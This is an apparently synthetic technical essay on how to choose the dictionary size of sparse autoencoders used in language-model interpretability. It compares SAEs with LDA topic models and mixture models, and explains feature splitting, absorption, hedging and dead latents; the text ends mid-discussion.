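# Choosing Dictionary Size for Sparse Autoencoders: Lessons from Topic Models

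## Dictionary size, the number of topics, and how the two models correspond

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to reconstruct the internal activity of another, usually much larger, network from a few active units at a time. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, use SAEs to turn activity they cannot read directly into a list of units they can inspect one by one. Researchers must choose the length of that list, called the dictionary size, before training, and published dictionaries range from a few thousand units to tens of millions.

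Statisticians faced a similar decision long ago. A topic model describes documents as blends of themes, and the analyst usually picks the number of themes, K, before fitting it. A mixture model sorts data points into groups, and the analyst again has to choose how many. SAE researchers could save themselves a lot of trouble by borrowing from the large literature on choosing K. How much they can borrow depends on which part of a topic model the dictionary size corresponds to, and two recent papers give different answers.

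### From activation vectors to a dictionary

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The network's architecture sets the vector's length, d. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that some neurons in image models produce a number that tracks one recognisable property of the input, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models, where many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space of activation vectors instead of a number of its own.

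Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored in directions that are not perpendicular can interfere with one another, but features that are rarely active seldom do so. Interference is also easier to limit in higher dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. They noted that it was unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks.

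If superposition does hold in a real network, an activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions taken from a long list, and the researcher's task is to find the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this with an older problem, sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap way of attacking it. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation vector x into M numbers, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation of x:

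$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one latent, the SAE's basic unit, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is that latent's direction. M is the dictionary size, and M divided by d is the expansion factor. Training minimises

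$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a coefficient λ. The penalty pushes most activations to zero. It only works if the decoder's columns have a fixed length, because training could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the columns to match. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this recipe to a one-layer language model. Anthropic, where they worked, put the result at more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, an expansion factor of about eight.

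The number of latents in an SAE is separate from the number active on a given input, whose average is called L0. With the L1 penalty, researchers can control L0 only indirectly, by trying different values of λ. Gao and colleagues used a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so k can be set directly and separately from M. In their fitted law for SAEs on GPT-4, the effect of dictionary size depends on k. Doubling the dictionary removes about 11 per cent of the reducible error (the part of the reconstruction error that shrinks as the dictionary grows) when 32 latents are active, and about 14 per cent when 128 are. A claim about dictionary size is therefore incomplete unless it also gives L0.

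Gao and colleagues also describe a limiting case that shows why a dictionary shouldn't be judged by reconstruction alone. If k is one and the dictionary grows without bound, the latents can cover the space so densely that every vector coincides with one of them. Reconstruction is then perfect, but the dictionary reveals nothing about the network's structure.

M is a width the researcher chooses for the SAE, not a count of anything inside the network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes this choice from the unknown number of features. Some latents never or almost never activate (dead latents): a dictionary of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 12 million live ones. Others overlap, or divide a concept between them in ways that change with M (splitting and absorption). Researchers also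 have no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last without insisting on it. Much of the literature uses "feature" both for the SAE's unit and for whatever that unit is supposed to capture. Calling the unit a latent and the property a concept is safer, because researchers are usually trying to find out whether a given latent captures a concept.

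### Mixtures, topics and K

In a mixture model, every data point comes from one of K components. For text, this is the mixture of unigrams, where each document has a single topic and all its words come from that topic's distribution. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) found this too restrictive for large collections and proposed a model, LDA, that lets one document draw on several topics.

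One of their own examples is a short news report from the Associated Press. The Hearst Foundation is giving $1.25 million to Lincoln Center, the Metropolitan Opera, the New York Philharmonic and the Juilliard School. Blei and colleagues had fitted 100 topics to 16,000 such articles. A topic here is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and they gave names to four of the topics after looking at the likeliest words: Arts (film, music, opera), Budgets (million, tax, spending), Children (children, women, families) and Education (school, students, teachers). LDA treats the report as if the following process had produced it:

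1. Draw the number of words, N, from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts.
2. Draw the topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α. These are K non-negative numbers that add up to one. For this report they might be a half for Arts, a fifth each for Budgets and Education, a tenth for Children, and next to nothing for the other 96.
3. For each of the N words, draw a topic according to θ, then draw a word from that topic's distribution. "Opera" might come from Arts, "million" from Budgets, "school" from Education.

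A mixture of unigrams assigns each document a single topic. According to Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, LDA's distinguishing feature is that all documents share the same topics, but each has its own proportions of them.

Fitting the model means inferring the topics and proportions likely to have produced the words. When Blei and colleagues applied the fitted model to the Hearst report, which they had kept out of the fitting, only four of the 100 topics accounted for a word or more of the text. LDA therefore has a distinction like the one between dictionary size and L0. K sets the number of topics, and α strongly influences how few of them a document uses. LDA also ignores word order, a weakness in this example because it spread the words of the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" over several topics.

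The original paper offers little guidance on choosing K, since its basic model assumes that K is known and fixed. Blei's later introduction uses 100 topics for 17,000 articles from *Science* and 20 for the *Yale Law Journal*, but doesn't justify either number.

### The SAE objective as inference in a topic model

The most direct way to apply lessons about K to dictionary size would be to show that an SAE is a topic model. Girrbach and Akata (2025) try to show this in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, accepted at ICML 2026. They start from LDA and replace its discrete words with small vectors. The "document" becomes an embedding, a single vector x that a neural network computes for a text or an image. To generate x, their continuous topic model first draws topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA, and a number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean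 ρ. For each contribution, it draws a topic k according to θ, a direction from a Gaussian centred on that topic's own direction μ_k, and a strength from a Gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the contributions, and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². The embedding of the Hearst report would be the sum of many contributions, most of them from Arts and some from Budgets and Education.

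Three assumptions simplify this process:

- The strengths follow the same Gamma distribution in every topic, with shape q and rate r.
- Given the proportions, the topics contribute independently of one another.
- Directions do not vary within a topic. The spread of each Gaussian shrinks to zero, and every contribution from topic k points exactly along μ_k.

Girrbach and Akata then take a limit in which contributions become infinitely many and infinitely weak: ρ goes to infinity and q to zero, while their product approaches a finite number κ. The total strength S_k that topic k receives then follows a Gamma distribution with shape κθ_k and rate r. Adding over topics, the overall strength s follows a Gamma distribution with shape κ and the same rate. The shares S_k/s follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters κθ, independently of s. When κ is large these shares lie close to θ, so Girrbach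 and Akata put θ in their place, which leaves

$$x = s\,W\theta + \varepsilon, \qquad a = s\,\theta$$

where the columns of W are the topic directions and ε is the noise. This already has the shape of an SAE's decoder, with a as the activations.

The last step is to look for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate: the single most probable setting of s and θ, given x and the prior distributions. Finding it means minimising

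$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Wa\|_2^2 + r s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k + \text{const}$$

If κ and every α_k equal one, both logarithmic terms vanish. Because the proportions sum to one, s is the sum of the activations, so rs equals r‖a‖₁, the L1 penalty. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss from above, apart from the bias terms, with λ = 2σ²r. Under this interpretation, K is the dictionary size, a latent is a topic, and the penalty coefficient encodes how strong activations are expected to be relative to the noise.

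The algebra of the final step is right, but the derivation requires a large κ to replace the shares by θ and then requires κ = 1 to obtain the L1 term. The variance of a share is θ_k(1−θ_k)/(κ+1). At κ = 1, this is half the variance that would result if a single topic, picked at random according to θ, took the entire vector, so the shares scatter widely around θ. The L1 objective is an exact MAP objective for the simplified model, but at κ = 1 that model approximates the continuous topic model poorly.

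A MAP estimate also depends on the coordinates used. Girrbach and Akata maximise over s and θ, whereas an SAE works with the activations a. Changing variables between the two adds a term, (K−1) log s, and the plain L1 penalty then corresponds to κ = K. This is equivalent to giving each activation an independent exponential prior, which is the textbook way to obtain an L1 penalty. The expected total activation under this prior is K/r, so widening the dictionary while keeping λ fixed raises the expected total for every input.

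The correspondence with SAEs in practice is limited in two further ways. First, the objective above describes the best activations for a given vector and given directions, but a real SAE has to produce its activations in one pass through the encoder while it is still learning the directions, so it may not find the best ones. Second, many current SAEs have no L1 penalty because they fix the number of active latents, as TopK does. Girrbach and Akata cover these SAEs in an appendix with a looser argument, in which each topic has a real chance of contributing nothing. The exact MAP estimate would then require a search over all possible subsets of topics, and the encoder's choice of k latents serves as a shortcut. This argument applies when each vector has few contributions, which is the opposite end of the model from the limit that produced L1.

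*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* shows that the L1 objective has the form of MAP inference in a simplified topic model with particular priors. This is a weaker claim than the one in the lay summary on the conference's page, which calls SAEs topic models "in a precise mathematical sense". The result is still useful for choosing a dictionary size, because it treats M as a number of components and so makes the methods for choosing K relevant. It doesn't give a value for M, because the derivation takes K as given. Girrbach and Akata use dictionaries of 3,072 and 49,152 latents in their experiments, and they don't present either number as the number of topics a reader would want. They call the latents "topic atoms" and merge them afterwards into 50 to 500 topics.

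### Latents as words

*Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez et al., 2025) connects SAEs and topic models differently. David Blei, the first author of the LDA paper, is a co-author. The paper builds a topic model on top of a trained SAE, leaving the SAE unchanged and using its latents in place of the words in LDA.

Zheng and colleagues run each document through a language model and record the SAE's activations at every token. They count a latent each time its activation exceeds the 80th percentile of its usual non-zero values. A language model then removes latents that look spurious or merely grammatical, which leaves each document as a table of latent counts, like the table of word counts in LDA. In the simplest variant, they fit an almost unchanged LDA to these tables, so a topic becomes a probability distribution over latents. For example, one topic from a collection of US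 congressional bills puts high weight on latents whose automatic descriptions mention immigration status, government policies and labour conditions.

Latents are a slightly imperfect match for words, because a position in a text holds exactly one word, whereas many latents can be active on one token, each at most once. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the way LDA draws counts does not fit this, and in another variant they use a binomial distribution that does.

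In this arrangement, the dictionary size corresponds to the vocabulary size. K, the number of topics, is separate and much smaller. Zheng and colleagues set it to 50 or 100, with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The two mappings correspond as follows.

| | LDA | SAE as a continuous topic model | Topics built over latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | a text | one vector | a text, as counts of latents |
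| Word | an entry in the vocabulary | a small push in some direction | a latent strongly active on a token |
| Topic | a distribution over words | a latent's direction | a distribution over latents |
| Number of topics | K | the dictionary size | K, here 50 or 100 |
| Vocabulary size | V | no counterpart | the dictionary size, after filtering |

If the vocabulary reading is right, the literature on choosing the number of topics, K, is less useful for choosing dictionary size than it seems. Topic modellers usually set the vocabulary size, V, by rules of thumb while preparing the data, rather than by comparing fitted models. For example, Blei and colleagues removed a standard list of 50 very common words, and Girrbach and Akata kept the 5,000 most frequent word forms for their text experiments. A finer vocabulary gives the topic model more distinctions to work with, and it would be odd to ask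 for the true number of words.

Zheng and colleagues have good evidence that latents can serve as words. They had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models' topics better described a document, and used these judgments to rank the models on eight collections, with two ways of presenting the topics for each. One of their models came first in 14 of the 16 rankings. Judgments from 68 human participants on two of the collections broadly agreed with GPT-4.1's. But all of these experiments used a single dictionary, so they don't show whether 4,000 or 60,000 latents would have made a better vocabulary.

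The two mappings are formally compatible, and Zheng and colleagues cite Girrbach and Akata's paper as concurrent work without disputing it. They differ in what they treat as a document. Girrbach and Akata have one vector for a whole text, while Zheng and colleagues have one for every token in it. A latent can be a component of an individual vector and also, at the level of the whole text, a word. Training an SAE on a language model's activations fits a model of individual vectors with M components, so M is better compared with K, the number of topics, for questions about fit. For questions about how people later use the latents, M is often more like the size of a vocabulary, and it is also closer to typical vocabulary sizes than to typical values of K.

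### Differences that affect the choice

Even where a latent does play the part of a topic, four differences get in the way of simply transferring methods.

LDA's proportions add up to one, so in the Hearst report a larger share for Arts means a smaller share for something else. SAE activations only have to be non-negative, so one latent can rise without another falling, and the total can differ from one input to the next. Girrbach and Akata added the strength variable to their model because, with proportions alone, a finite set of topic directions could not cover the whole embedding space. Dividing the activations by their sum gives proportions but loses the strength. A method that compares documents by their topic proportions at different values of K therefore needs adapting before it can be applied to activations at different values of M.

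Topic models compress the vocabulary into a much smaller number of topics. Blei and colleagues, for example, tried at most 200 topics on an Associated Press collection with 23,075 distinct terms. An SAE dictionary usually has more entries than the activation vector has dimensions (d), and Girrbach and Akata's larger text SAE has 64 times as many. The number of entries in such a dictionary does not by itself restrict what the SAE can reconstruct. With only 2d latents, one for each direction along each axis, and no limit on how many are active, an SAE can reconstruct every vector exactly without explaining anything about it. The restriction comes from sparsity, and Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches d. In LDA, by contrast, a small K constrains the model whatever value α takes.

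A third difference concerns probability. LDA assigns a probability to every document, averaged over all the topic proportions the document might have had:

$$p(w \mid \alpha, \beta) = \int p(\theta \mid \alpha) \prod_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{z_n} p(z_n \mid \theta)\, p(w_n \mid z_n, \beta)\, d\theta$$

This is the marginal likelihood of the document, where w is the document's words and β is the topics' word distributions. It can't be computed exactly, so Blei and colleagues use a lower bound, but it is well defined and means the same thing at K = 50 as at K = 100. Blei's introduction also treats the topics as unknowns to average over, which gives the evidence for a whole collection. An SAE has no such quantity, because it returns a single point estimate of the activations for each input and doesn't account for alternatives that would have fitted nearly as well. Its training loss is not a substitute,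 because a wide SAE can always copy a narrow one and leave the extra latents inactive, so the best achievable training loss never gets worse as the dictionary grows. Girrbach and Akata's derivation doesn't solve this problem. The constant at the end of their objective contains the normalising factor of the Dirichlet prior, which is (K−1)! when every α_k is one. This factor can be ignored when K is fixed, but it changes with dictionary size.

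The last difference is in what people want from the model. In a footnote to the LDA paper, Blei and colleagues write that "we make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their usefulness for representing distributions over words. An analyst who takes that view can keep a 50-topic model and a 100-topic model of the same newspaper and use whichever suits the question at hand. Interpretability researchers tend to want latents that match concepts the network itself uses, and Shi and colleagues stress that establishing such a match takes evidence beyond good reconstruction and sparsity. By that standard, two dictionaries of different sizes that divide the same activity differently cannot both be right about every concept, and it matters a great deal what happens to a particular latent when M doubles.

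## What happens to concepts as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a concept could have one latent in a small dictionary and several in a larger one. For example, a smaller SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary text characters, while a larger one had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. This became known as feature splitting.

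A larger dictionary is expected to make finer distinctions, but it is odd that the general latent disappeared just when there was more room for it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) considers whether splitting is evidence that networks don't represent hierarchies of concepts. It probably isn't, because the training objective splits hierarchies even when the network represents them.

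### Splitting

A small example shows why. Suppose the network has one direction, p, for base64 and three more, c₁, c₂ and c₃, for three kinds of base64 text. All four directions have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The three kinds are equally common and never overlap, and base64 text always belongs to one of them. Every activation vector from base64 text is then p + cᵢ for some i. (Biases play no part here.)

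A reader would want four latents, one for the parent concept, base64, and one for each of its three children. Two would be active on each input, both with activation 1, so the L1 penalty would be 2. But a dictionary could instead have one latent per child, pointing along (p + cᵢ)/√2, where p is the parent's direction and cᵢ is the child's. A single latent with activation √2 would then reconstruct the input exactly, with a penalty of about 1.41. The objective is therefore lower without a separate base64 latent, even if the dictionary has space for one.

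| Dictionary | Latents | Squared error per input | L1 cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent blended with a third of each child | 1 | 2/3 | 1.15 |
| One combined latent per child | 3 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Parent and children separate | 4 | 0 | 2 |

These figures assume a penalty coefficient close to zero. A larger coefficient shrinks all the activations, but the combined latents never do worse than the separate ones.

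The parent's direction is still present in all three combined latents, so the SAE has lost no information about base64. What it lacks is a single latent that a researcher could use to detect base64. The visible sign of splitting is that the inputs that activated one latent in a small dictionary activate several different latents in a larger one. These latents also tend to have similar decoder directions. In the example, any two of them have a cosine similarity of one half, whereas the children's own directions have a similarity of zero. (A later section covers ways of finding such groups across two trained dictionaries.)

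Splitting does little harm if the researcher can find all the parts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Two latents may be more useful than one for some purposes. But Shi and colleagues point out that the usual evaluations may not reveal a split.

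### Absorption

Now suppose that some base64 text belongs to none of the three kinds. The dictionary needs a parent latent for that text, but for all other base64 text, one latent that combines parent and child still has a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents. The best solution therefore keeps a parent latent that activates only when no child is present. Someone who looked at its strongest examples would call it a base64 latent, even though it doesn't activate on most base64 text.

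This is absorption, and Chanin and colleagues prove that it lowers the L1 cost. They consider a parent f₁ and a child f₂ that never occurs without it, and let a number δ between 0 and 1 set the degree of absorption. The parent's encoder direction is f₁ − δf₂, so the parent latent activates less when the child is present. The child's decoder direction is f₂ + δf₁, which supplies the missing part. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the expected L1 cost is

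$$P(\text{both})\,(2-\delta) + P(\text{parent alone})$$

The cost falls steadily as δ rises to 1, where the parent latent no longer activates on any input containing the child.

The proof lets the child's decoder column grow longer as δ increases, which SAE training usually prevents. If the column has length one, the L1 penalty on inputs containing both concepts is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds, though absorption reduces the penalty by less. Training with a fixed number of active latents instead of an L1 penalty also favors absorption, because it frees a latent to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulation with a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that limits active latents across a batch rather than for each input.

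The hierarchy doesn't have to be perfect either. In another simulation, the child occurred with the parent 95 per cent of the time and alone the other 5 per cent. The parent latent activated at 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a word, a concept whose presence nobody could dispute. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters, then gave another word and left the model to supply its first letter.

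For every letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the activation vector, and looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. There was usually an obvious match, but no SAE classified words as well as the probes did. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 activated instead, as it did on variants such as "SHORT".

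Chanin and colleagues found good causal evidence that latent 1085, the latent for the word "short", had absorbed part of the more general concept "starts with S". Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as latent 6510's usual activation, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. When they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, setting it to zero no longer had much effect.

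They then turned the case into a rate, as follows:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. If adding another latent to a small classifier raises its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) by more than 0.03, count it as part of a split.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents activates.
3. For each such word, find the latent whose removal most reduces the model's preference for the right letter.
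4. Count a case of absorption if that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It appeared in every SAE they examined, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they had trained on two other models. In a separate test, they tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the one for another letter. This worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

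Two widths, one four times the other, show the direction of the effect but not how quickly absorption grows. First letters may also be an unusually bad case, since thousands of words start with each letter and a wide dictionary can give many of them their own latents. However, the rate is conservative because it leaves out cases where the general latent activates weakly instead of switching off, and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a different token.

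Changing L0 does not solve the problem either. At low L0, the letter latents made few false identifications but missed many words. Raising L0 reduced the misses but added false identifications, and the best value differed from letter to letter. In practice, absorption shows up as puzzling exceptions to an otherwise clear latent. To find them, researchers have to start from examples of the concept and check which latents activate, because the latent's strongest examples leave out the inputs on which it fails to activate.

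### Hedging

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but mixes concepts together in a single latent, as the first two rows of the table show for the base64 example. If the dictionary's only latent points exactly along the parent's direction, the squared error is 1. Adding a third of each child's direction reduces the error to two thirds, because one of the children is always present, so the best single latent for reconstruction matches no concept exactly.

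Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, gave the effect its name. They trained SAEs with a single latent on artificial data containing two concepts with perpendicular directions. The outcome depended on how the concepts occurred together:

- If they were independent, the latent matched the first concept, although the SAE's bias picked up some of the second.
- If the second occurred only alongside the first, on a fifth of those inputs, the latent's similarity with the second was about a quarter of its similarity with the first. A stronger L1 penalty did not help.
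- If the second was merely more common alongside the first, the latent was a mixture under a weak penalty and matched the first concept under a strong one.
- If the second was less common alongside the first, the latent contained a negative amount of it, whatever the penalty.

An SAE with two latents recovered both concepts in the two correlated cases. In the strict hierarchy, a second latent would lead to absorption instead. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term in the objective, while absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

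To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and continued training for another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents. If an old latent had been a mixture, a new latent should take over part of it, and the old latent's decoder direction should change accordingly. The hedging degree measures this change:

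$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\big\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\text{new}}(\delta_i)\big\| - \big\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\text{random}}(\delta_i)\big\|\Big)$$

Here L is the original dictionary size and δᵢ is the difference between latent i's direction in the extended SAE and in the copy. The formula takes the part of δᵢ that lies in the span of the 64 new directions and subtracts what 64 random directions would give.

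On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues tried widths from 128 to 65,536. The hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it did not reach zero at any width. L0 had much less effect than width. They also examined a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent activated on references to CSS style files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link such files, and hedging should occur between features related in this way.

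The curve probably exaggerates the benefit of width. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50%, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only about 0.1%. If each new latent affected the same number of old ones at every size, the average over all L latents would still fall as L grew. Some of the movement could also come from absorption. Chanin and colleagues rule this out because absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged. But absorption does change the child's direction, so a new latent for a parent concept could change the directions of existing latents for its children. The curve is weaker evidence for how much hedging remains at a given width than the case study and simulations are for its existence.

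Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no width is free of both. In a hierarchy, hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, whereas absorption subtracts it. Nested (Matryoshka) training, described in a later section, is meant to exploit this opposition.

### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell derives splitting, absorption and hedging from one set of conditions. The theory concerns the L1 objective with the best possible activations for every input, without the limits of an encoder. At an optimum, no small change in the activations can lower the objective, and this restricts which latents can appear together. Take two latents whose decoder directions are at an angle θ, and suppose that latent 2 is sometimes inactive. Dorrell's condition then reduces to

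$$\min_{i:\,z_1^{(i)}=0}\frac{z_2^{(i)}}{\bar z_2}\;\le\;1-\cos\theta\;\le\;\max_{i:\,z_1^{(i)}=0}\frac{z_2^{(i)}}{\bar z_2}$$

where z₁ and z₂ are the activations on input i and z̄₂ is latent 2's average over all inputs. Only inputs on which latent 1 is inactive count towards the minimum and maximum.

Suppose latent 1 stands for "dog" and latent 2 for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so the minimum and maximum are both zero. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. A dictionary with distinct latents for a parent and its child therefore can't be optimal, whatever the angle between them. Splitting satisfies the condition by replacing "dog" with one latent per breed, which makes the latents mutually exclusive. Absorption satisfies it by restricting "dog" to the breeds that have no latent of their own. Dorrell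 therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

Independent concepts cause much less trouble. If latent 2 is sometimes inactive and sometimes reaches twice its average while latent 1 is inactive, the pair satisfies the condition at every angle.

A similar condition applies to concepts that the dictionary leaves out. An optimal dictionary need not represent such a concept at all if the concept varies widely while each of the dictionary's latents is inactive. But if the dictionary has a "dog" latent and no "labrador" latent, it has to blend the labrador direction into "dog", even if the two directions are perpendicular. This blending is hedging, and the derivation does not rely on a particular simulation.

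Dorrell checked the first condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none of the 14 million pairs violated it on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French or German Wikipedia, to code, or to other layers of the model. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a certain grammatical latent was. The result fits the theory, but the test is easy to pass because, even in a large sample, one stray, strong activation of a child latent without its parent is enough to move the upper limit. Passing also doesn't show that a latent matches a concept.

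### How far splitting can go

The base64 argument applies to any input with two active latents pointing in different directions. A single latent aligned with their combined contribution would reconstruct the input just as well with a lower L1 penalty, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. Therefore, if the dictionary is wide enough, the objective has an optimum with at most one active latent per input.

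Dorrell works out how many latents are needed in terms of rays, half-lines that start at the SAE's decoder bias. All the inputs on one ray can share a latent, because they differ only in strength. Inputs very close to the bias don't need one, since the penalty outweighs the gain from reconstructing them. Dorrell shows that, with a penalty of 2λ‖z‖₁, an extra latent can lower the objective only if some input still has a reconstruction error vector longer than λ. In one simulation, Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and four of the latents were active, one for each arm.

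The base64 example has three rays, so its dictionary would have at most three useful latents. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and two vectors seldom lie on exactly the same ray. Splitting could therefore continue until almost every distinct input outside the small region around the bias had its own latent. This is close to Gao and colleagues' limiting case of an unlimited dictionary with one active latent.

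Adding latents can keep improving the L1 objective past the number of concepts in the network. The point where it stops improving depends on the sample of inputs and the penalty. Dorrell's result describes ideal solutions, and a real encoder may never get near this limit. TopK SAEs also have a different objective. Still, finding new, narrower latents each time the dictionary doubles does not show that the network contains as many concepts as the dictionary has latents.

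### Surplus latents: dead or duplicated

Suppose the base64 dictionary has a fourth latent. The other three already reconstruct everything with the lowest possible L1 penalty, so the fourth cannot improve the objective. It can stay inactive on every input, which makes it a dead latent, or it can point in the same direction as one of the others and share its activation. If one latent has activation √2 on an input, two identical latents could have √2/2 each, or they could be active on different inputs. The reconstruction and the L1 penalty are the same in every case, so the objective does not favour a dead latent over a duplicate.

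TopK fixes the number of active latents at k for each input, so two identical latents that are active together waste one of the k places. Duplicates that are active on different inputs don't have this problem.

Dead latents are easy to recognise, since a researcher only has to count activations over a large sample. Their meaning is less clear. A latent may be dead because it has nothing to contribute, but it may also be a casualty of training. With a ReLU encoder, a latent that is inactive on every input gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so ordinary training can't revive it. Some training recipes add an auxiliary loss for this reason. A large share of dead latents is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has reached a sufficient size, and a small share may only reflect a good auxiliary loss. (The next section deals with counts of active latents at different sizes.)

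Duplicates have nearly identical decoder directions, and their top examples look interchangeable. Split latents can look similar at first, but unlike with true duplicates, some property of the inputs predicts which of the two is active. For the two "L" latents, that property is whether the letter is capital or lowercase.

### What a prior does with surplus components

The choice between empty and duplicate components also arises in mixture models. If the data come from k₀ components and the analyst fits a larger number k, the model can still reproduce the true distribution exactly. The surplus components can have zero weight, or they can copy existing components and split the weight with them. The analyst can't distinguish between these solutions from the data alone.

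Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models* (2011), proved that in a Bayesian analysis the prior can settle the matter. Their prior on the weights p₁, …, pₖ behaves like a Dirichlet distribution, with a density proportional to

$$p_1^{\alpha_1-1}\cdots p_k^{\alpha_k-1}$$

Let d be the number of free parameters in each component, not counting its weight. (This d has nothing to do with the length of an activation vector.) Under some regularity conditions, the result as the amount of data n grows is:

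- If every αⱼ is less than d/2, the surplus components empty. Their combined weight falls below n^(−1/2+ε) for any small positive ε.
- If every αⱼ is greater than d/2, two or more components tend to merge, each keeping a substantial weight.

The proof compares how much prior probability lies close to each solution. A surplus component is emptied when its weight is near zero, whatever its other parameters are, and the prior probability of this shrinks like n^(−α/2). It duplicates an existing component when all d of its parameters are close to the right values, whatever its weight is, and the prior probability of this shrinks like n^(−d/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The probability that shrinks more slowly dominates, so the threshold is α = d/2. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, d = 2 and the threshold is α = 1, the value at which all combinations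 of weights are equally likely.

Rousseau and Mengersen recommend small values of α because empty components are easier to interpret than duplicates. When components merge instead, both the weights and the choice of which components merge can vary. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) builds on the theorem by deliberately fitting too many components and estimating the number from those that stay occupied. Analysts may not need to set α by hand. *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning* (2024) shows that when the mixture has too many components, estimating α from the data drives it towards zero, and eventually below the threshold.

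Topic models have a related result. LDA usually has a symmetric prior, under which every topic is equally likely to appear in a document before anyone has seen the words. Wallach, Mimno and McCallum (2009), in *Rethinking LDA*, compared this with an asymmetric prior that allows some topics to be common everywhere and others rare. After N_d words of a document, of which N_{t|d} belong to topic t, the probability that the next word also belongs to topic t is

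$$\frac{N_{t|d}+\alpha m_t}{N_d+\alpha}$$

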